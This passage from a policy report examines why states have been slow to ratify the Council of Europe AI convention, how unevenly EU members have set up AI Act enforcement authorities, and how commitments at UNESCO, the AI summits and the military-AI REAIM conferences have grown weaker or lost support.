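The EU took 20 months to get from signature to ratification, although it already had detailed AI legislation. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the treaty in early 2026, the full Parliament followed in March, and the EU deposited its ratification in May at a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. In Dinheiro Vivo's interview *Paulo Cunha*, Cunha, who led the Parliament's work on the treaty, argued that Europe could not protect itself as a "technological island". He was sure that ratification would have a "contagion effect" and other continents would follow. In the five months after the EU ratified, one state signed and none ratified, though five months is a short time to judge by.

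None of the 27 EU member states has signed the convention separately, but the EU's ratification binds them because Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes agreements concluded by the Union binding on its members. Their obligation arises under EU law and extends only as far as the EU's own powers, as the EU's declaration on territory makes clear. National authorities will do much of the implementation, but the EU is the party to the convention and must report to the Conference and answer to other parties.

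The convention allows EU states to join as well, and Article 27 requires those that do to apply EU rules in their dealings with each other. But once the EU has common rules on a subject, its members can lose the power to make treaties that would affect those rules. This probably explains why none of them has signed, though some may also see no point in signing when the EU already has.

The arrangement makes it harder to bring the treaty into force. The 27 EU states make up more than half of the Council's membership, and many have large, experienced ministries, but their combined ratification counts as one of the five required and does not count toward the three that must come from Council member states.

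### Where six other signatories stand

The United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Japan, Canada and the United States had signed the convention but not ratified it by 23 October 2026. The treaty record does not include their reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from each country's procedures and politics.

British law requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The government can then ratify it without a vote if neither House has objected, so the parliamentary stage alone cannot explain a two-year delay. British governments usually make sure that domestic law complies with a treaty before they ratify it. That preparation can take much longer, and it can stop if ministers lose interest.

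Canada's government follows a similar practice of giving its parliament 21 sitting days to consider a treaty. A bill to regulate AI companies lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, a month before Canada signed the convention. Canada could still choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, but the bill was the most obvious way to apply the principles to them in full. Japan's constitution requires the Diet, the national legislature, to approve treaties.

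Switzerland is the clearest case of ordinary delay. In February 2025, before signing, its government announced that it would ratify and asked officials to prepare the necessary legal changes for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament's work comes after that, so a Swiss ratification by October 2026 would have been well ahead of schedule.

Norway is outside the EU but adopts many EU laws through the European Economic Area, and in 2025 it consulted on a national law to apply the AI Act. It has promised to apply the convention's principles fully to companies, so it has good reason to finish that law before ratifying the convention.

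In the United States, the obstacle is more likely to be political. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, although presidents conclude many international agreements without Senate consent. The Biden administration signed the convention less than five months before leaving office. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration has no obvious reason to ratify the convention.

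### Is the signature the point?

Portfolio summarises a less innocent explanation from Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is hard law because it is a treaty rather than a code of ethics, but its function is so far mostly expressive because the institutions it provides for have not started work. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty without having to change its laws straight away, because the wording is broad.

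Ratification adds little to the credit a government gets for signing, and it carries more risk. Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties will interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out. It may gradually form common expectations of what AI regulation should contain. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may be wary of limiting their policy choices, especially if their competitors have not accepted the same duties.

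Portfolio also gives a more mundane explanation, which is that ratifying takes more work than signing. Ministries have to consult each other, lawyers have to compare the treaty with existing law, and parliament may have to approve it or pass new rules.

If ordinary delay is the main cause, governments should be visibly preparing to ratify, and those with the least left to do should finish first. The EU, which had already passed the AI Act, fits this pattern, as does Switzerland. North Macedonia signed in May 2026. According to the local news site Meta.mk, its government planned to carry out a pre-ratification analysis and then align national law with the convention, with institutions, experts and civil-society groups taking part. This suggests the government was interested in more than the signing ceremony, though announcing an analysis takes little effort.

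Other evidence fits Jimoh's view more easily. Nine states signed on the first day, and more than two years later none of them had ratified. Britain could have completed the parliamentary stage many times over in that period. The North Macedonian justice minister, Igor Filkov, especially welcomed the flexibility that the convention gives states to adapt measures to their own systems. He presented this as helping implementation, but it also lets states sign without committing to much. Eighteen signatories have said nothing about private companies, but this is weaker evidence because the treaty allows them to wait until they ratify.

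There is another reason to doubt Jimoh's point about the Conference. The Conference can only make recommendations, and a party that dislikes its direction can leave on about three months' notice. The first parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force, so a government worried about the Conference's direction has some reason to join early and help write them. A government that stays out avoids the Conference's scrutiny but can't stop the Conference from starting, because no single state can block entry into force.

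On present evidence, ordinary delay explains more of the record than a deliberate preference for signing without ratifying. Jimoh's account fits the United States better than it fits Switzerland or North Macedonia. Both explanations can also apply at once, since the convention sets no deadline for ratification and a minister who has already received public credit for signing has little reason to put ratification ahead of other business. A government that had its laws ready and still did not ratify would be clearer evidence of a deliberate preference.

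### Two older treaties of the same organisation

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime has the same basic threshold for entry into force, five ratifications with three of them from member states. It opened for signature in November 2001 and reached that number in March 2004, after 28 months. The AI convention had one ratification after 25 months, so it is behind, but not yet by an extraordinary margin.

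The first five states to ratify the Budapest Convention on cybercrime were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania now belong to the EU. Small and medium-sized states that were willing to move early brought that treaty into force, but most of them now act on AI through a single EU ratification.

The six countries discussed above all signed the Budapest Convention on the day it opened for signature, and all eventually ratified it. Norway and the United States took almost five years, Britain and Switzerland almost ten, Japan more than ten and Canada more than thirteen. Given this history, their failure to ratify the AI convention within about two years is very weak evidence of their intentions.

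The Budapest Convention spread far beyond Europe and had more than 70 parties by the end of 2024. Its parties help each other preserve and obtain electronic evidence and keep contact points open around the clock, so police in a state that joins can expect faster help with cases whose data is held abroad. The AI convention reserves far fewer benefits for its parties. Article 25 encourages them to include non-members in exchanges of information and to help non-members act in line with the treaty. A state that joins gets a seat at the Conference and, if it is outside the Council of Europe, pays a share of the Conference's costs.

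The Council's data-protection treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, shows how a threshold can hold back an agreement that many states have ratified. In October 2018 the Council opened a protocol to modernise the treaty, and the updated version is known as Convention 108+. For the first five years, the protocol could enter into force only if every party to the original convention ratified it. From October 2023, 38 ratifications would be enough to bring it into force among the states that had accepted it, but only about 30 states had ratified by the start of 2025.

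That number would have satisfied the AI convention's rule several times over, so the AI convention's difficulty is not a demanding threshold. Convention 108+ also shows that entry into force is a poor measure of support, since a treaty with 30 ratifications may not be in force while one with five is. The AI convention could soon enter into force with five, binding the EU and four small states while the countries with the largest AI companies have signed but not ratified it.

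A newer treaty from outside the Council shows that slow ratification need not mean a treaty is weak. Dozens of states, including Britain, France and China, signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in late 2025. *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* (2026), from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, reports that the treaty had three of the 40 ratifications it needs. FIRE objects that the treaty does too much, because it would have states share personal data with each other and order companies to keep government searches secret. Signatories such as Malaysia and Namibia were also working on national cybercrime bills. FIRE does not show that the treaty caused those bills, and a government may well change its law before it ratifies.

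## The EU AI Act: one law, 27 national administrations

As an EU regulation, the AI Act needed no ratification. It entered into force in all 27 member states on 1 August 2024, and its duties have applied in stages since February 2025. Differences between member states therefore come from how each government has carried it out. These differences also affect the Council of Europe's convention, because the EU applies it to companies through the Act.

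### What each state had to do

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing count as high-risk and must meet detailed requirements. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and most other systems face no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, which companies can build into many products.

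National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, notes that researchers expect this split to make enforcement uneven.

Each government had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that test AI systems. Only some high-risk systems need such a test before they go on sale, including certain biometric systems and products like medical devices that already required independent testing. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. It can demand documents, data sets and source code, order a company to correct a system, and impose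 fines.

Where a state has several market surveillance authorities, one of them must act as its single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the contact point as the office through which the AI Office and other states' authorities reach a country's regulators.

Governments also had to write national penalty rules by the same date. The Act sets the maximum fines. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Each state decides how far the fines apply to its own ministries and agencies.

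Article 70 requires each state to name its authorities, which is the easy part, and also to give them adequate money, staff and technical resources and let them work independently.

### How many states have done it

Nobody has kept a single consistent count of the states that have appointed authorities. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) and Marcelin both relied on the public list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which gives only each state's single point of contact and marks appointments that are not final. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, instead searched each country's laws and announcements for a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. 陈's *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (2026) reports the latest figures, which come from an article Politico published on 8 November 2026.

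| Date | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | ECO News | States on the Commission's list | 7 of 27 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | States on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| April 2026 | European Commission | States on its own list | 8 of 27, three of them not final |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | States with both kinds of authority | 9 of 27 |
| 8 November 2026 | Politico, as reported by 陈 | States with a final decision | 11 of 27 |

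The last figure follows from Politico's count of 16 late states, which the Commission confirmed. Ten of them had made a provisional decision but had not yet formally adopted it. The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had not chosen an authority 15 months after the deadline.

The sources disagree about individual countries. In April the Commission's list omitted Denmark, Finland and Hungary, although the Future of Life Institute found that all three had named authorities in law by January. The institute rated Hungary "clear" because a 2025 government decree gave the job to the minister for enterprise development, yet Hungary is among Politico's six. Perhaps the government never notified Brussels, or later changed its plans. Estonia and Greece had no authority in June but were not among the six in November, so they had presumably made at least a provisional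 choice by then. Any of these totals could be off by two or three states, but by every count most governments were late.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS, counts the existing regulators of products, banks, insurers and personal data, and reaches the far more generous conclusion that states have complied. The argument is fair for lifts and medical devices, because the regulators that already inspect them can take on the AI inside them. It is much weaker for a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, because no product inspector is clearly responsible for either.

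Governments did much better at identifying the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data-protection authorities, which the Act required them to do by November 2024. By June 2026 all 27 had done so, though Hungary and Latvia listed one body each and Belgium, Germany and Spain listed 20. These bodies already existed and had their own powers, so governments mostly just had to list them. A market surveillance authority usually needs new legal powers first, and ministries may disagree about who should have them.

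### Ireland, Germany and Austria

Ireland moved early, and Euronews (2025) reported in mid-September 2025 that its government had named some 15 authorities and considered itself one of the few in the EU fully ready to enforce the Act. The government named them through Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025, a type of regulation that an Irish minister can make without a parliamentary vote. All 15 market surveillance authorities are existing bodies. Ireland also has four notifying authorities: two ministers, the medicines regulator and the communications regulator. The enterprise minister serves as the single point of contact until a new National AI Office, planned for August 2026, takes over.

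Germany needed an act of parliament to designate its authorities. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, dates the ministry's draft to 11 September 2025, after the deadline had passed. A change of government in May 2025 probably contributed to the delay, and the ministry had to consult the federal states and industry associations. The cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026, but in mid-June it still had to pass both chambers. The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, both the main market surveillance authority and the notifying authority, while specialised regulators keep their own fields.

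The choice of legal instrument explains part of the gap, but other countries that also needed a statute were quicker. Denmark's statute took effect on the day of the deadline and Italy's about ten weeks later.

Lack of money does not convincingly explain why some member states took so long to name their authorities. Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta had all done so by June 2026, while France, Germany and the Netherlands were still working on legislation. Cyprus gave every role to a single commissioner, whereas the Dutch draft of April 2026 divided the work among ten regulators, two of which would coordinate. Small administrations have fewer ministries that need to agree, which may have mattered more than their budgets. But Ireland named 15 authorities without a long delay, so a complicated design can still be set up on time. Some governments probably also gave the task a low priority.

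Ireland and Germany cannot be compared in the same way on staff and budgets. The Future of Life Institute's country-by-country overview records laws and offices but not posts or spending, and the Commission's list gives only names. Article 70 requires each state to report its authorities' resources to the Commission every two years, but does not require anyone to publish the figures. An Irish regulator that was given the AI Act as an extra task but no extra inspectors would look the same in the table above as one that had hired fifty. The 11 states that had finished by November had named their authorities, but that does not show what resources those authorities have.

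Austria prepared early for the Act and then stopped. It set up an AI Service Desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator. The desk advises companies about the Act, and a 2023 government plan suggested that it would eventually become a market surveillance authority. Austria also has an advisory board of experts, a forum for ministries and another for outside groups. But in November 2026 it had still not chosen the authority that would enforce the Act.

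### Whether the Commission can force them

The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law. It starts with a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the government two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of the breach, and then go to the EU's Court of Justice. On its web page about the authorities, the Commission warned that it might open this procedure against any state that missed the August 2025 deadline.

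The Commission apparently had not opened formal proceedings against the late states by late November 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to ask it to do so, according to the Greek business site Ot.gr. He would have had little reason to ask if it had already started. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* describes a large batch of September 2026 letters to member states, and the AI Act is not among the laws it mentions.

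The Commission can pursue many states at once. That September batch included letters to 26 states over rules for hydrogen and gas markets and to all 27 over industrial pollution. But those cases concerned directives. When a state fails to report how it has put a directive into national law, the Commission can ask the court for a fine in its first case. When a state lacks an authority required by a regulation such as the AI Act, the Commission must normally win one judgment, wait to see whether the state complies, and bring a second case before the court can impose a fine.

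A closer parallel is the EU's Deforestation Regulation, which required states to name enforcement authorities by 30 December 2023. On 19 November 2026 the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to do this properly (EUbusiness, *November 2026 EU infringements package*, 2026). Bulgaria had named authorities for every commodity except rubber. So the Commission does pursue such failures, but it took almost three years to begin. At the same pace, it would send the first letters over the AI Act around June 2028.

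The Commission may also feel poorly placed to complain, because it proposed postponing much of the Act in November 2025, little more than three months after the states missed their deadline.

### What a missing authority means in practice

The Act binds companies whether or not their government has named an authority. An Austrian firm that uses a banned system is breaking the law even if no Austrian office can fine it under the Act. The firm may avoid a fine for a while, but if it sells the system in Ireland or Italy, the authorities there can investigate. The gap may hurt a more careful competitor, which pays for compliance and has no regulator to explain vague provisions.

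Testing bodies in states without a notifying authority are also harmed, because they need that authority's approval to start work under the Act. Makers of AI systems are less affected, since in most cases they can use an approved body in another member state.

People who have been harmed can lose the Act's main remedy if their country has no market surveillance authority to receive complaints. For example, an employee in Vienna might suspect that her company's software reads her emotions during video calls, which the EU has banned since February 2025, with limited exceptions. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but Austria doesn't have one.

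She could complain to the AI Office in Brussels through its online tool, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. She would have to give her name and contact details, and the tool covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises. The Office can forward a complaint to the responsible national authority, but only if one exists. She could also go to the data-protection authority, a works council or a court, but they would apply other laws. A complaint under the AI Act would not have won her compensation in any case, but it might have led an authority to stop the software.

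A business based anywhere in the EU can complain directly to the Commission under Article 89 if it has built a product on another company's general-purpose model and suspects that company of breaking the Act.

Even a state that has passed a law to implement the Act can leave gaps. Four days after the transparency rules took effect in August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor for them and no route for complaints. The Future of Life Institute had rated Denmark "clear" because its 2025 law named the Agency for Digital Government as coordinating authority. Both can be right if the 2025 law, which was passed on time, covers only the duties that already applied, such as the bans, and not the later rules on chatbots and deepfakes.

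### The part of the Act that Brussels enforces

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office used the mildest of these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety and security, including outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to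 more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

A provider that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies' models had been involved in security incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

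Evaluating a frontier model takes many more people than asking questions about it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the Commission's evaluation unit just before the powers took effect. The unit is only part of the AI Office, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports both the Office and the national authorities. Still, 36 people are few to check the claims of companies that can each assign more staff than that to a single model. By early October, the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

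In November, several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a company has used.

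The Commission was quicker than most national governments, but its task was simpler. It had to set up one office and watch a few dozen companies, and it did not need a new law from each of 27 legislatures. It is not yet clear whether it enforces the Act better, because the only step it had publicly taken by late November was to ask for information.

The EU has nonetheless moved more supervision to Brussels. Since the amendments of July 2026, the AI Office also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. For example, it supervises a chatbot from a company that trains its own models. This reduces the harm a government can do by implementing the law late, at least for the best-known products, but national authorities still supervise hiring software from smaller firms.

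### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for most high-risk systems would have started to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in fields such as recruitment, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

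Legal 500 notes that the law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not in place on time.

The first reason is strong because the Act describes many high-risk duties in general terms, such as having a system for managing quality, and relies on standards to turn them into requirements an engineer can follow. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The EU recognised the first of these standards on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), and it covers only quality management. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have bound companies for ten weeks before the EU recognised any standard.

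Starting on time with so many authorities missing would also have been unfair, because companies in Ireland would have faced inspections while their competitors in Belgium did not. Chayes and Chayes have this kind of transitional problem in mind when they argue for patience with states that are moving towards compliance.

But the states had caused the second problem themselves by missing a legal deadline, and the EU then used that failure as a reason to give companies more time. Governments that expect another postponement have little reason to hurry. Before the EU decided, 31 organisations objected in a letter published by the digital-rights group epicenter.works that governments were about to give their opinion on "stopping the clock" when almost none had met their own obligations. They asked the Commission to use its powers to make governments meet them.

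Lawmakers tried to prevent that by setting new dates that do not depend on when the remaining standards appear. The states' own deadline is still August 2025, the date Politico measured them against in November.

The negotiators also disagreed about what the Act should require, a dispute that more inspectors would not have resolved. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* describes how one round of talks collapsed. The European Parliament wanted to leave AI in some industrial products mainly to the laws that already covered those products, but the Council, which represents the member states, resisted. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Siemens both supported lighter rules for industrial AI.

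Some critics wanted larger changes. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only gained the EU time.

The delay will have lasting effects, though. Except for systems meant for public authorities, which have separate rules, a high-risk system on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

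On balance, the delay in standards justified a postponement more clearly than the delay in naming authorities did. Naming an authority requires a political decision more than technical expertise, and several of the EU's smallest states had done it. The late governments' actions before December 2027 will be better evidence of their intentions. From then on, certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's rights and send the results to their market surveillance authority, which they will be unable to do in any state that still has none.

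### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt many EU laws through the European Economic Area (EEA), but EU regulations do not apply to them automatically. A joint committee of the EU and the three states must first add a regulation to the EEA Agreement, and a national parliament may then have to consent. The AI Act therefore works more like a treaty for these countries, since each can delay it before it takes effect there.

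In June 2026 the Act was still under review for inclusion in the European Economic Area agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attended meetings of the European AI Board as observers. Member states use the board to coordinate their work on the Act. Iceland and Liechtenstein had not settled on authorities. Norway had not yet named a notifying authority and expected its national AI law to take effect that summer, but it had already chosen its communications regulator as coordinating supervisor and single point of contact. It did so before the Act required it to, while six member states that were legally required to choose a main supervisor had still not done so in November.

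## Agreements without ratification: UNESCO, the AI summits and military AI

Everything a government does under a non-binding agreement is voluntary, as was Norway's early choice of an AI supervisor. A state can fall behind the others only by not endorsing the text, or by endorsing it and then doing little.

### UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It recommends that governments protect human rights and keep AI transparent, fair and under human oversight. Governments do not sign a UNESCO recommendation. The General Conference adopts it for the whole membership, which did not include the United States in 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) is therefore not quite right to say that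 193 countries signed the Recommendation, or that it is the only international text on AI to rest on consensus among all recognised countries. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, which explains why *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 194 committed states.

The recommendation is voluntary, but UNESCO's constitution attaches two procedural duties to any recommendation. Each member must put the text before its competent authorities within a year and, when the General Conference asks, report on what it has done. A government could meet both duties while reporting that it has changed nothing. When UNESCO announced the text, it said it would ask for regular reports on "progress and practices".

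The United States gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again. Under the agency's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year, so the United States was still a member in November 2026 and was due to leave on 31 December. After that it will no longer have to report on the recommendation, but little else will change, because the recommendation never obliged it to adopt any particular policy.

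UNESCO's main tool for turning the recommendation into policy is a readiness assessment, launched in December 2022 after member states asked for a way to establish how prepared they were. It checks whether a country's laws are adequate and whether its officials have the technical skills to apply them. Chile was the first country to complete it. According to the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, a regional AI index, a Chilean consultancy under contract to UNESCO did the work with the government in under a year. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) reports that India's assessment drew on more than 600 people from government, universities, companies and civil society.

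UNESCO originally aimed to support more than 50 countries, according to the technology site ITEdgeNews. The Latin American index later counted about 50 countries using the method, 14 of them in Latin America, and ITU put the number UNESCO had worked with at nearly 60 in 2025. That is less than a third of UNESCO's members, and neither figure is a count of finished assessments. Countries are still joining, and Kazakhstan began only in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports 26 national assessments complete and 10 under way in July 2026, but these are a separate series and do not count towards UNESCO's total.

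Chile also provides the best evidence that UNESCO influenced national policy. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, and UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. The timing is consistent with that account, but the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, an approach found in the EU AI Act and not in the UNESCO text, so the EU probably influenced the bill at least as much as UNESCO did.

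In other countries, the order of events suggests that UNESCO's assessment did not prompt the government to act. Kazakhstan passed an AI law in November 2025, half a year before it started its assessment. El Salvador's national AI agency helped to produce the country's assessment report, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, so the agency must have existed before the report. Governments already working on AI seem to be the ones that finish an assessment, which is the same selection problem that von Stein found among IMF members. Effects on budgets are even harder to trace, because a ministry that hires AI specialists has no reason to attribute the expense to a UNESCO text.

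Many of the governments that UNESCO works with have little capacity to act on its assessments. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, against 67 per cent worldwide, and that AI specialists from poorer countries often move abroad. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. Nigeria and Kenya had bills before their parliaments, though critics of the Kenyan bill said it lacked effective enforcement. A free assessment is useful to these states, but the regulator it recommends still needs funding.

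### Four summits and four texts

The AI summits have no permanent organisation that could ask for reports. Each host drafts a text and invites the other participants to endorse it.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 states and the EU; ministers' statement: 27 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
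| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states and organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 states and organisations by 24 February | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date of the count. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, reported 88 on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 endorsers, made up of 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two announcements.

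The Bletchley declaration focused on the dangers of the most capable AI models, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Its endorsers resolved to work together on these risks and to support a shared scientific effort to understand them. They kept that promise, and an international panel of researchers has since published two full reports on AI safety.

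At Seoul, ministers agreed to work out thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but endorsed neither of the main texts.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds, so within nine months of Seoul governments had dropped the summit's most concrete plan. The statement focused on access to AI, sustainability and inclusion, and only "noted" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

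The New Delhi text is even weaker. Governments "take note" of six initiatives, among them a charter on wider access to AI resources, and "recognize" or "acknowledge" most of the rest. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety". Its closest equivalent to Bletchley's warning is a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. The strongest phrase comes at the end, where the endorsers "remain committed" to advancing their shared aspirations.

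### Did the summits buy support with weaker wording?

The table seems to show that they did, since the text with the fewest commitments has the most names. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, Cuba and the United States are all on the New Delhi list, and it is hard to imagine a demanding text on AI that all six would accept. Such wide agreement is weak evidence of cooperation, for the same reason that Downs and his colleagues distrust high compliance with easy treaties.

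The effect is smaller than the numbers suggest, however. Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, so the total of 28 states there depended on the invitations as much as on willingness to sign. India invited far more governments and wanted as many endorsements as possible. A better comparison is one government's response to two texts. The Trump administration refused the Paris statement in 2025 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the New Delhi text contains no threat of regulation. The hosts and the diplomatic circumstances also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the change.

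Britain does not fit this argument neatly. Its government said it declined the Paris statement because the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The same reasoning should have led it to refuse the New Delhi text, which it endorsed. Either Britain's stated reason was not the main one, or it found refusing easier when the United States was refusing too.

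Fortune (2026) fairly judged the New Delhi summit big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments", but none of the earlier summits produced binding commitments for states either. After Seoul, the summit texts no longer included a shared statement of the risks that worried governments or a plan to set thresholds for those risks, both of which a later negotiator could have built on.

### Military AI: from The Hague to A Coruña

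The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its texts became more detailed while its support shrank.

| Conference | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
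| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

The first two rows are based on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. It counted 40 endorsers of the third text in late February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 in early July. A longer version of the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, implies that China endorsed neither of the two earlier texts. But according to RSIS and 2023 news reports from The Hague, China endorsed the first.

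The A Coruña text sets out 20 principles. States affirm that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training, all of which a well-run army would want anyway. They also agree to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which each state judges for itself.

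Yet 50 of the 85 states present did not endorse the text at the conference. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of their relationship, had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the threat of an American annexation of Greenland, and says the conference took place months late, by which time governments had lost some interest. The United States had actively supported the earlier conferences, but Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported beforehand that the country would not drive the discussions this time.

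The Spanish list offers some support for the delegates' explanation. Five of the 27 EU states are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five are on NATO's eastern side and most depend heavily on American protection, so they had reason to avoid a text that the United States had declined to endorse. But Finland and Romania are in a similar position and both endorsed it. The list does not include reasons, and governments do not have to explain why they did not endorse a non-binding text.

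The drafters had already left out the most contentious ideas, so a demanding text cannot explain the loss of support. In 2025, an independent commission set up through REAIM had made five core recommendations. The A Coruña text took up two and omitted the other three: a permanent forum for dialogue, a network of experts to help states build capacity, and a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds the last omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk. Britain, France and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the A Coruña text.

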